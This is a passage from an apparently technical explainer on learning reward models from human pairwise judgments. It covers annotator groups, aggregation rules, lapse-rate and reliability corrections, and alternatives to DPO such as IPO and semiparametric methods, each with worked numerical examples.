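The coffee drinkers satisfy this condition. At temperature $x$, the iced-coffee drinker's log-preference is $-8x^2-40x$ plus a constant, and the hot-coffee drinker's is $-0.5x^2+2.5x$ plus a constant. The iced-coffee drinker's exact opposite would want coffee as far as possible from $-2.5$, and nobody in the simulation does. The argument covers only rewards of this quadratic form. Dumoulin and colleagues' networks could have learned other shapes, so it didn't guarantee their success.

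Groups that are identifiable in principle can still be hard to recover in practice. Anonymous pairs reveal groups only through departures from the pattern a single Bradley-Terry annotator would produce, and a slightly wrong logistic link can also cause such departures. The departures can also be tiny. In the example with cold, lukewarm and hot coffee, cold beats lukewarm 50.45% of the time, and it would take roughly 50,000 judgments of that pair for its lead over an even split to reach twice the standard error.

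### Asking the same person twice

A second answer from each person makes the groups much easier to detect. Suppose each annotator in the three-coffee example compares cold with lukewarm and then lukewarm with hot. Annotator 1 prefers cold and then lukewarm with probability $0.909\times0.900=0.818$, and annotator 2 does so with probability $0.100\times0.091=0.009$. The average across the two annotators is 41%. If the two answers were independent across the pool, it would be $0.505\times0.495$, or 25%.

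With 100 people, that is about 41 versus 25, with a standard error of about 4. Asking 100 people two questions each therefore reveals a division that would barely show in tens of thousands of single answers.

The excess over independence has a simple formula. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two groups' probabilities on the first question and $\delta'$ the difference on the second. Then

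$$P(\text{both})-P(\text{first})\,P(\text{second})=w_1w_2\,\delta\,\delta'.$$

Here the joint frequency is $0.25\times0.809\times0.809=0.164$. If each person answers two of the three possible comparisons, the data supply three joint frequencies in addition to the original three, giving six frequencies for five unknowns. Developers need a label that links each person's two answers, but they don't need to know who the person is.

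Repeating the same question separates lasting disagreement from chance. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, code each answer as $+1$ or $-1$ and prove that the covariance of one person's two answers equals the variance between people in their average answers. They call this persistent disagreement and write it as $\tau$. It can also be calculated from two disagreement rates:

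$$\tau=2\,\big(D_{\text{different people}}-D_{\text{same person}}\big).$$

For cold against lukewarm, two randomly chosen annotators disagree 50% of the time, while the same annotator gives two different answers 17% of the time, so $\tau$ is about 0.65. If everyone were merely undecided, both rates would be 50% and $\tau$ would be zero. This estimate assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know their tastes. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, the estimate will be too large.

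Some annotators may have no preference and pick at random because the form forces them to choose. An option to abstain can distinguish them from people who are torn between the options, which repeating the question can't do. Saravanan and colleagues simulated three populations with matching pairwise results. In one, most disagreement was due to chance; in another, people had lasting differences; in the third, many had no preference. A rule that used only anonymous choices did little better than guessing which was which. Only repeated questions combined with an abstain option reliably identified all three.

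Their simulation used 512 ordinary judgments for each question, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with an abstain option. Real datasets have far fewer. MultiPref, for instance, has four judgments per pair. Developers would have to pool evidence across similar questions with a fitted model, which adds further assumptions.

Response times may also help, since people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) assumes that evidence builds up in a person's mind until it reaches a threshold, which is the same for everyone. Under this assumption, choices and response times from an anonymous pool are enough to estimate the population's average preference, but the method doesn't identify the groups. It also depends on the shared threshold, and some annotators are more cautious than others. With long chatbot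 answers, I would guess that reading speed affects response times at least as much as strength of preference does.

### Methods for groups and individuals

The most direct method is to record who made each judgment and give the reward model that label, as Dumoulin and colleagues suggest. But a new user has no label, and one person rarely supplies enough judgments to fit a reward model. Dumoulin and colleagues also suggest using background facts such as age or location, which helps only if those facts predict what people prefer.

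Chidambaram and colleagues show how much data is needed to recover an individual's reward. Taking the log-odds of a person's choice probabilities gives linear equations for $\beta$. Solving them requires knowing the probabilities for at least as many independent pairs as there are features. A raw embedding of 4,096 numbers would need at least 4,096 pairs, and estimating each probability would require repeated answers.

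Learned reward features reduce this burden. Barreto and colleagues, in the work on individual preferences discussed earlier, use many people's judgments to learn a small set of shared features. For a new user, developers then need to fit only the weights on those features. These weights vary continuously from person to person, so developers don't have to decide how many groups there are. The method works less well for someone who cares about a quality that the shared features miss.

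Chidambaram and colleagues' own method, EM-DPO, sorts annotators into groups and trains a language model for each. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first calculates the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to group $k$,

$$\gamma_{i,k}=\frac{w_k\prod_j P_k(\text{choice }j)}{\sum_\ell w_\ell\prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice }j)},$$

where the products run over all of that annotator's choices. The second retrains each group's model with DPO, weighting every judgment by $\gamma_{i,k}$, and updates the group shares $w_k$.

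If the two groups' preferences in the coffee example are already known, someone who picks cold over lukewarm has a 90% probability of belonging to annotator 1's group. If the same person then picks lukewarm over hot, the probability rises to 99%. In practice, the groups and their preferences have to be learned together, and the result can depend on the starting guess.

One test simulated people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, using each country's answers to opinion polls. Each of the 1,500 training users answered 32 questions. EM-DPO averaged 73.5% accuracy across the four countries, compared with 73.0% for a single DPO model and 74.0% for models trained with the true country labels. Because even the true labels improved on the single model by only one percentage point, this test is a weak measure of how well EM-DPO recovers the groups.

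A harder test used three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, and only one choice per user.

| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2, opposite of 1 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, true groups known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

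Using choices among three options helped with the opposed personalities, as the theorem predicts, but most of the gap to the results with known groups remained. These scores also come from matching each personality with the trained model that suits it best. A deployed system would first have to work out which model to give a new user.

Developers could also look for a set of reward functions calibrated to pairwise disagreement, without recovering groups. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, then 70% of the reward functions in the set should rank A above B. This requires several judgments per pair, or a good estimate of how they would split, but developers don't need to know which annotator made each judgment.

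However, different sets of rewards can be calibrated to the same judgments. Suppose annotators split 50–50 on every pair of coffees. In one calibrated set, half the rewards rank the drinks cold, lukewarm, hot, and the other half rank them in reverse. In another, half rank them lukewarm, cold, hot, and the other half rank them in reverse. Lukewarm is nobody's favourite in the first set and half the population's favourite in the second. A calibrated set therefore preserves the disagreement among annotators, but its rewards may not match the preferences of any real group of them.

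### One model for several groups

Developers who have identified the groups must still decide how to serve them. A chatbot that can identify its user can adapt its answers, but developers may have only one model to offer, or may want everyone to get the same answer on a question of fact or safety. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) studies what one model can achieve when its users are of several types, each with its own reward function.

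They first ask which ways of combining the types' rewards make sense. Adding 5 to all of one type's rewards doesn't affect that type's choices, so it shouldn't change which answer wins. Some familiar rules fail this test, including the rule that maximises the lowest reward. Suppose type 1 has rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B, and type 2 has 3 for A and 1 for B. The rule picks B, but if we add 5 to both of type 1's rewards, it picks A.

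Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, any rule that scores an answer using only the annotator types' rewards for that answer must be a weighted sum of those rewards plus a constant. They treat the plain average as the natural choice because unequal weights would need justification.

Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret of any group, where regret is the group's reward under its own best model minus its reward under the shared one. A constant added to a group's rewards cancels in that subtraction, so the proof doesn't rule the method out. In the poll test, the method cut the worst group's regret from 3.18 under ordinary DPO to 1.73, and all of the remaining regret fell on one group. Both approaches still have to treat the groups' reward scales as comparable.

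Developers who choose the average reward can't recover it from anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues extend the earlier impossibility result to every continuous link function. If we multiply everyone's rewards in any population by 100 and then add indifferent people until they make up 99% of the total, the average rewards stay the same, but 99% of the judgments become coin flips. Larger multiples, with correspondingly more indifferent people, bring the data arbitrarily close to pure chance, whatever the ranking by average reward is.

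Linking two judgments from the same person allows a partial correction. Let $\Delta$ be the reward difference between two answers for a random type, with mean $\bar\Delta$. Ordinary DPO treats the pooled choice probability as $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$. The correction adds the next term that matters:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)]\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta).$$

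Linked judgments let us estimate the variance, using the same covariance as in the repeated-question calculation. In a small simulation with three types of annotator, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise, while the corrected version moved towards the answers with the highest average reward. A correction stronger than the one derived from theory worked even better.

An exact method exists if every type judges every pair, but it uses only the unanimous judgments. For types that follow the Bradley-Terry model,

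$$\frac{P(\text{all pick A})}{P(\text{all pick B})}=\prod_u\frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)}=e^{\sum_u\Delta_u},$$

so the log-odds among unanimous judgments equal the sum of the types' reward differences. Dividing by the number of types gives the average. In the coffee example, both annotators pick cold over lukewarm 9.1% of the time and both pick lukewarm 8.2% of the time. Half the log of that ratio is 0.053, exactly the difference in average log-preference. But the annotators agree on only 17% of trials, and the method throws the other 83% away.

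Shirali and colleagues prove that a broad class of methods cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types of annotator, a loss must discard every judgment on which the types disagree if it trains the language model directly, depends on the answers only through the model's probabilities, and reliably finds the best policy. As the number of types grows, unanimous judgments on divisive questions soon become rare.

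They tested the unanimous method on Llama 3 8B with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The tuned model's ranking agreed with the true average reward in 71.7% of cases, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO on anonymous judgments. The figures for separate reward models were 93.9% and 89.6%. The comparison favors the method because the simulation redrew the judgments on each pair until all three types agreed. Human annotators would have to be paid for the discarded rounds.

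The practical alternative is to fit a reward for each type, average the rewards, and use the average to relabel the data before running DPO. This uses all the judgments, but it requires training and storing several reward models, and it brings back the problem of identifying the types.

The rule for combining groups' preferences can change which option ranks first. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 5,101 Americans' answers about how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, grouped by political leaning. Ranking by average reward put "not at all likely" first, while Borda count put the next option up the scale first, although it was only the second or third preference of each group. The groups were known in both calculations, so the difference came from the rule. Shirali and colleagues call the choice between such rules a social and policy question.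 A policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight, and no amount of preference data would show whether that was right.

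## Wrong assumptions about annotators' errors

Annotators who agree about which answers are better still make mistakes. The Bradley-Terry model assumes these mistakes are common when two answers are close in quality and very rare when they are far apart. Under this model, the worse answer wins about once in 400 comparisons when the reward gap is 6. Annotators who sometimes click the wrong button or stop reading halfway will pick the worse answer much more often.

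Suppose all annotators share one true reward, so that real disagreement plays no part. A more general rule for their choices is

$$P(A\succ B)=(1-\lambda)\,F\big(k\,(r_A-r_B)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

The reliability parameter $k$ scales the reward gap, and the link function $F$ turns the scaled gap into a choice probability. A larger $k$ means fewer mistakes. The lapse rate $\lambda$ is the share of answers the annotator gives at random, half of which are right by chance. The Bradley-Terry model sets $F$ to the logistic function $\sigma$, with $k=1$ and $\lambda=0$.

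*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes both kinds of carelessness. In one version, an annotator is either fully committed or labels at random, and in the other, a commitment level multiplies the reward gap. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a temperature equal to $1/k$. Doubling the temperature halves every reward gap, so an annotator who was right 90% of the time on a pair would be right 75% of the time.

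Assuming the wrong $k$ does little harm if all annotators have the same $k$. The fitted rewards are then $k$ times the true ones. Developers can correct for this by also multiplying the penalty coefficient $\beta$ by $k$, but no such adjustment corrects for lapses.

### One answer in ten at random

Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model nine times out of ten and pick at random otherwise. Developers who don't know this fit the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

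| True reward gap | Better answer wins, no lapses | Better answer wins, 10% lapses | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 90.7% | 2.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 94.8% | 2.90 |
| No limit | 100% | 95.0% | 2.94 |

The fitted gap cannot exceed 2.94, because annotators pick even a very bad answer 5% of the time. Small gaps shrink by about a tenth, and a gap of 6 shrinks by half.

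Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 6, 3 and 0. The gaps between A and B and between B and C each come out as 2.28, which adds up to 4.56, but comparing A and C directly gives 2.90. As with the inconsistent annotator earlier, no single set of rewards fits all three pairs, so the result depends on which pairs developers sampled. The last column shows how much tuning with $\beta=1$ multiplies the odds of A against C.

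| Pairs compared | Fitted gap, A to C | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Only A with B and B with C | 4.56 | 96 |
| All three equally often | 3.89 | 49 |
| Almost only A with C | 2.90 | 18 |
| True rewards | 6 | 403 |

If the starting model wrote C 100 times as often as A, the true rewards would lead it to write A 80% of the time. With a fitted gap of 2.90, it would write A 15% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 would double the fitted gap to 5.80, close to the true value, but it would also turn a true gap of 1 into 1.77.

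Developers who know the lapse rate can put it into the formula and recover the true gaps. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, express the same model using a flip rate, the chance that a label is reversed. A rater who answers at random 10% of the time has a flip rate of 5%. For large gaps, the correction is sensitive to the assumed rate. If developers assume a flip rate of 4%, they estimate the gap of 6 as 4.31, and if they assume 5.5%, no finite gap fits.

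Conservative DPO, a common remedy for noisy labels, shrinks the gap further. It smooths each label. With 5% smoothing, for example, a recorded win counts as 95% of a win, and the true gap of 6 would shrink to 2.23. Smoothing protects against trusting single labels too much, but it doesn't correct for lapses.

### When the ranking survives

Assuming the wrong link function often leaves the order of the rewards intact. As long as the true choice probability rises with the reward gap, annotators are more likely to choose a better answer than a worse one over any given alternative. If developers sample all pairs equally often, the better answer therefore has a higher Borda count and, by the theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues, gets a higher fitted reward.

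When developers compare only some pairs of answers, a reward model that ignores annotators' lapses can rank the answers in the wrong order. Suppose four answers A, B, C and D have true rewards of 6, 5, 3 and 0, and annotators lapse 10% of the time. Developers compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. The fitted model puts A 2.90 above D, C 2.28 above D, and B 1.68 above C, so B is 3.96 above D and outranks A. These rewards reproduce all three observed frequencies exactly, so the data contain no sign of the error. If A and B are equally likely before tuning, tuning with $\beta=0.1$ makes B about 40,000 times as likely as A, whereas the true rewards would make A about 22,000 times as likely as B.

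A reward model can rank the answers to each prompt correctly and still lead tuning astray, because a language model tends to carry its habits across prompts, and tuning weighs gains on some prompts against losses on others. Suppose a habit improves the answer to one prompt by 6 and makes the answers to two others worse by 2.5 each, a total gain of 1. If annotators lapse 10% of the time, the fitted changes are +2.90 for the first prompt and −2.01 for each of the others, a total loss of 1.12, so tuning would discourage a habit that helps on average.

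### Near-certain preferences

The logistic link also causes problems when annotators rarely err. An answer that wins every comparison has no finite best-fitting reward. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that the optimal tuned model then gives the losing answer zero probability, however strong the KL penalty.

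This can happen even when the true preference isn't certain. If people prefer A 80% of the time and three of them judge the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three pick A. With one judgment per pair, the observed frequency is always 0 or 1. The cause is partly a shortage of data, but the logistic link makes the effect worse. Moving a win rate from 98% to 99% adds about as much to the reward gap as moving it from 50% to 67%.

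Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model gives some protection, because developers regularise it and it never reaches the infinite rewards that would fit best. DPO lacks this protection because it trains no separate reward model. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves a related result. When an implicit assumption of DPO fails, starting from the optimal policy under the penalty and widening the gap between winner and loser lowers the DPO loss further. In practice, stopping training early limits the damage.

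Their own remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), changes what training maximises. They write the general objective as

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that supplies the compared answers. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, setting $\Psi$ to the log-odds gives RLHF and DPO. IPO sets $\Psi(p)=p$, which can't exceed 1, so the penalty always counts. The loss on a recorded judgment becomes

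$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

DPO keeps widening the gap in log-probability between the winner and the loser, while IPO aims for a fixed gap. Suppose A always beats B and the starting model gives each a probability of one half. DPO's optimum then gives A a probability of 100% at every $\beta$, while IPO's gives it $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 51% at $\beta=10$, 62% at $\beta=1$ and 99% at $\beta=0.1$.

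The experiments behind IPO used only three or four options and no language model. With three options in a clear order, DPO put all its probability on the top one at every penalty strength, while IPO stayed near the starting model when the penalty was strong. In a four-option example, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that DPO chose an option that wins about half its comparisons instead of one that beats every rival 75% of the time. This result is harder to accept, because the Borda theorem rules it out for a fully trained model if the pairs were drawn evenly. Uneven sampling or incomplete training may be responsible.

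Like Borda count, IPO uses only the average probability of winning, so a huge improvement counts for little more than a decent one. Using IPO therefore replaces one distortion with another if the developer cares about the size of the reward.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO sets the same target distance for every pair, which exaggerates differences between close answers and understates those between very different ones. The objection holds for pairs with a single judgment. When several people judge a pair and disagree, their targets partly cancel, so an 80–20 split leaves 60% of the full distance. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues more broadly that neither DPO nor IPO applies the KL penalty properly where the judgments don't cover the starting model's outputs. The proof that IPO has a unique optimum does assume such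 coverage, and without it infinitely many policies minimise the loss.

### Annotators of unequal reliability

When some annotators are more careful than others, it matters which annotators judge which pairs. If developers assign annotators to pairs at random, every pair gets the same mix of careful and careless judgments, and the combined judgments follow the average of the annotators' individual link functions. Mixing nine careful annotators with one who always guesses gives the 10% lapse rate of the earlier example.

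If annotators aren't assigned to comparisons at random, the fitted rewards can rank responses in the wrong order. Suppose A's true reward is 4 higher than C's, and B's is 3 higher than C's. A careless annotator with $k=0.5$ compares A with C, and a careful one with $k=1$ compares B with C. The fitted gaps are 2 and 3, so B ranks above A. Similarly, if specialists judge the medical questions and hurried crowdworkers judge the rest, the same true gap could look larger on the medical questions.

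The natural fix is to record who made each judgment and estimate each person's reliability. Crowd-BT, a 2013 method that Luo and colleagues cite, assigns each annotator a probability of reporting the true preference rather than its opposite. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) fits a Bradley-Terry model with an offset and a slope for each clinician who judged its answers, and the slopes help remove noise from the final scores.

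Estimates of annotators' reliability are less accurate when there are only two possible answers. *REALM* (2026) estimates one expertise number per annotator while fine-tuning a language model on their labels, without any verified answers. It ranked the annotators correctly in all fifteen settings tested. On four datasets with several answer categories, the estimate for a reliable annotator with a true expertise of 0.9 was between 0.81 and 0.99. On a dataset with two categories, it was 0.28, because a binary label carries too little information to separate expertise from chance. The same weakness probably applies to pairwise comparisons, which are also binary, though REALM didn't use them.

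Ghafouri and colleagues propose measuring reliability directly. Their score would combine an annotator's consistency over time, across rewordings of a question, across orderings of the answers, and across related questions. Developers would then give inconsistent annotators less weight in the loss. This reduces the shrinkage but doesn't remove it. If half the judgments come from people who guess, giving those judgments a quarter of the normal weight lowers the effective lapse rate from 50% to 20%.

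### Errors that vary with the pair

Some pairs are harder to judge than others for reasons unrelated to the reward gap. Two long proofs may differ greatly in quality and still be hard to rank, while a small difference between two one-line answers can be obvious.

When some pairs are harder to judge than others, the fitted ranking can be wrong even if annotators are right more often than not on every pair and developers sample all pairs equally. Suppose the true order, from best to worst, is A, B, C. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 55% of the time (a hard pair), and B to C 95% of the time (an easy one). On average, A wins 57.5% of its comparisons and B wins 67.5%, so the reward model ranks B first.

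Luo and colleagues try to identify individual bad labels. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each comparison a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the probability that its label matches the true preference. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, ½ makes the comparison uninformative, and 0 reverses the label. Training alternates between updating the language model and these weights. A penalty keeps most weights at exactly 1, so only labels that strongly contradict the current model get a lower weight.

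They also prove a limit on any such method. Suppose the true reward gap $d$ is known and a label is equally likely to be sound or reversed. The best possible test, using one judgment, still errs with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}},$$

which is 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3. Finding every reversed label among $n$ comparisons requires gaps of about $\log n$, or 11.5 for 100,000 comparisons. Their guarantee for RW-DPO is more modest. With rewards that are linear in known features, and a first fit that already points in roughly the right direction, the method recovers the direction of the rewards and the reversed labels on pairs with large enough gaps.

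In their language-model test, Luo and colleagues reversed 10% to 30% of the labels. RW-DPO's win rate didn't fall as the share of reversed labels grew, and the method beat DPO trained on the clean labels. Correcting the reversed labels can't explain why it beat DPO on clean ones, so some of the gain must come from elsewhere, perhaps from giving less weight to labels that were already doubtful. Outside the laboratory, the method risks dismissing many labels from a minority with different tastes, because it treats a label that contradicts the model as a likely mistake.

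Near-identical answers cause another difficulty, even with perfect labels. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) proves that a neural network can come arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable logistic loss on such a pair and still rank it wrongly, because the network can only give the two answers almost equal scores. The paper therefore requires a margin between scores that grows with how different the answers are in meaning. This addresses the loss and the network but does not change the annotators' link.

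### Learning the link from the choices

Developers who doubt that the link is logistic can estimate it from the data. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) alternates between fitting the competitors' strengths and fitting the link, which may be any rising curve. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) applies the idea to language models without a separate reward model.

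He starts from the same closed form as DPO. For the optimal policy $\pi^*$, the reward gap between two answers is a constant times

$$t(A,B)=\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)},$$

so the choice probability is $\Psi(t)$ for some unknown rising curve $\Psi$. Econometricians call this a single-index model, because everything about the two answers that affects the choice passes through one number.

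The choices alone don't fully determine $t$, because if we replaced every $t$ with its cube and adjusted the curve to match, the predicted choices would be the same. To find the optimal policy, we need to know $t$ only up to a constant multiple, since a fixed limit on the KL divergence then sets the scale. We can learn this much about $t$ because gaps must add up. If $t(A,B)$ and $t(B,C)$ are both 1, then $t(A,C)$ must be 2, but cubing gives 1, 1 and 8. Kallus proves that, given at least three possible answers and a rich enough variety of gaps, only multiplication by a constant keeps the sums right. In the lapse example, 2.28 and 2.28 don't add up to 2.90. This mismatch spoils the Bradley-Terry fit, but a method like this can use it to learn the correct curve.

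Kallus offers three ways to train the model.

| Method | Treatment of the link | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| PSPO | Fits the best rising curve for each candidate policy | Reaches the optimal policy with enough data, at no known rate |
| OSPO | Estimates a smooth curve by regression and plugs it in | Error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for simple policy classes |
| RSPO | Fits no curve; ranks pairs by how large their gap should be | Similar for simple classes, slower for flexible ones |

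In one flexible case that Kallus works out, halving the error takes about 16 times as much data with OSPO and about 4,000 times as much with RSPO.

Kallus tested the methods with a link made by averaging two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions. At the largest shift, annotators pick the better answer 56% of the time when the reward gap is 1 and 94% of the time when it is 2. Across 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 judgments each, all the methods did well when the link was logistic, but DPO got worse as the shift grew. OSPO did best throughout, and PSPO was less accurate but steady. RSPO also got worse, because the version Kallus could train replaces the ranking objective with a logistic loss, which the theorem doesn't cover.

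A second experiment tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 5,000 prompts, with another model's scores as the true rewards. The wrong link again hurt DPO more than the new methods, but this time RSPO was the most stable and the other two were noisy. Because there were four runs and the choices were simulated, Kallus says the results should be read qualitatively. They support the claim that a wrong link can hurt DPO, but they don't show that the assumed link differs enough from human annotators' actual link to matter.

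The method still assumes one curve for all pairs. Kallus also considers errors that vary with the pair, assuming only that the better answer is more likely to win. The choices then show only which answer is better in each pair, which in general isn't enough to determine the optimal policy. The theory also assumes that the language model can represent the optimal policy and that the compared answers cover what the starting model writes.

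### Using only the direction of a preference

In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying (2025) avoid estimating reward gaps. Their algorithm nudges the policy's parameters in a random direction, and annotators compare outputs from the old and new versions. The algorithm then moves the parameters in that direction or the opposite one, depending on the majority vote. The link between reward gaps and annotators' choices only has to be smooth, rising and symmetric, so that annotators choose each of two equally good outputs half the time.

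The algorithm provably approaches a stationary policy, one that small changes no longer improve noticeably, but this may not be the best policy. The error bound also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which is discouraging for language models with billions of them. Every step requires fresh comparisons, so the method can't use an existing dataset.

The experiments used two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and simulated judges with either a logistic or a linear link. DPO, the reward model and ZPG all assumed a logistic link. ZPG is an earlier method by Zhang and Ying that estimates gap sizes. Evolution strategies, which keep the preferred policy, did not assume any particular link. The table gives average returns, where higher is better.

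| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model and RL | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Evolution strategies | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

When the link changed, Sign-SZPO lost about 50 points on each robot, while ZPG lost about 390 and 250. Zhang and Ying write that most of the other methods dropped significantly, but DPO and the reward model hardly changed on Hopper. Evolution strategies, which assume no link, lost over 400 points on Hopper, so part of a drop can come from the linear judge being harder to learn from. The most informative comparison is between Sign-SZPO and ZPG, because the two algorithms are otherwise alike.

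As in the Pell Grant example, a majority vote can also favour a change that makes the average worse. The proof deals with this by having annotators compare the average quality of two large batches of outputs. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to do that accurately, and their experiments compared pairs of individual outputs rather than batches.

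## Annotators who judge something other than the model assumes

Unlike careless annotators, who make mistakes in judging the quantity the reward model is meant to learn, some annotators judge a different quantity, perhaps carefully. For example, someone watching a robot might judge where it is heading, while the model assumes they are judging the total reward it has earned so far. Someone who sees only a log of the work can judge only what the log shows. In these cases, collecting more judgments or using more attentive annotators would measure the wrong quantity more precisely.

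### Collected reward and regret

In robotics and games, annotators usually compare short clips of behaviour. At each step, the agent is in some state, such as a position on a map, takes an action and earns a reward. The usual annotator model adds up the reward within each clip and puts the difference between the two sums into the logistic function. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people don't compare clips this way, because the sum doesn't account for the states in which the agent started and ended.

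They propose that people compare regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best decisions. Write $V^*(s)$ for the largest total reward the agent could still expect to collect from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the largest total it could expect if it took action $a$ first. Then

$$\text{regret}=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],\qquad P(\text{clip 1}\succ\text{clip 2})=\sigma\big(\text{regret}_2-\text{regret}_1\big).$$

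Each term in the sum is the value lost by taking an action instead of the best one available, so a clip in which every action is optimal has a regret of 0. If transitions are deterministic, the intermediate $V^*$ terms cancel, and regret equals $V^*$ at the start minus the sum of the collected reward and $V^*$ at the end.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point of reward for every step it takes before reaching a goal five steps away. One clip shows the agent taking two steps away from the goal, and the other shows it taking two steps towards the goal.

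| | Two steps away | Two steps towards |
|---|---|---|
| Collected reward | −2 | −2 |
| Best total available at the start | −5 | −5 |
| Best total still available at the end | −7 | −3 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

The collected rewards are equal, so the usual model predicts that annotators will split 50–50. The regret model predicts that they will prefer the second clip with probability $\sigma(4)$, or 98%.

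The two models can also favour opposite clips. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has collected more reward because it has lost nothing so far, but it is about to crash, whereas the second has made the best of a bad position. Chance can make the models disagree too, as when a winning lottery ticket earns a large reward although buying it was probably a bad decision.

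### The delivery experiment

To compare the models on real choices, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the game. Each move loses 1, or 2 on brick. Coins add 1 and roadblocks subtract 1. Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned these values as dollar amounts, practised driving the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 judgments from 50 people.

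Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate the collected reward and regret of every clip. They fitted the reward scale separately for each model and tested the models' predictions on judgments left out of the fitting.

| Annotator model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50% for every pair | 0.69 |
| Collected reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted the choices better, but neither model predicted them well. A model that gave every recorded choice a probability of 57% would have a loss of 0.57, and a loss of 0.62 corresponds to 54%.

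A more direct test compared pairs of clips with the same difference in collected reward. People still tended to choose the clip that improved the van's position more (rank correlation of at least 0.3), which collected reward can't explain.

Knox and colleagues also fitted rewards under each model and computed the best way to drive according to those rewards. With about 180 judgments or more, both models led to nearly optimal driving. With only about 20 to 90, the regret model did so more often, so the main disadvantage of assuming collected reward was that it needed more data. But this comparison favors the collected-reward model, because the researchers had gathered a second batch of pairs specifically to help it. Without that batch, it led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

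The experiment may also have favoured regret. Participants had practised whole games and knew the aim was to maximise the van's earnings, so they had reason to think about where each clip was leading. In a harder task, they might not recognise the best decisions. However, Knox and colleagues made the best route difficult to find from most positions, so regret performed better even though people often couldn't calculate it exactly.

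### What the choices can reveal

If annotators do compare collected reward, developers may be unable to work out from their choices what the agent should do. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that loses 10 half the time and wins the other half. An annotator who compares collected reward without error ranks a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss, whether a win pays 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if a win pays more than 10. An annotator who compares regret prefers the better decision however the gamble turned out, so their choices distinguish the two cases.

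Random mistakes can help with the gamble, since their frequency shows how large the differences are. They don't help when a task can last for different lengths of time. If both clips have the same number of steps, adding 2 to the reward of every step leaves the difference in total reward unchanged. But in the example with the goal, adding 2 turns a loss of 1 per step into a gain of 1, so the agent should now avoid the goal and keep walking, although the predicted choices are the same.

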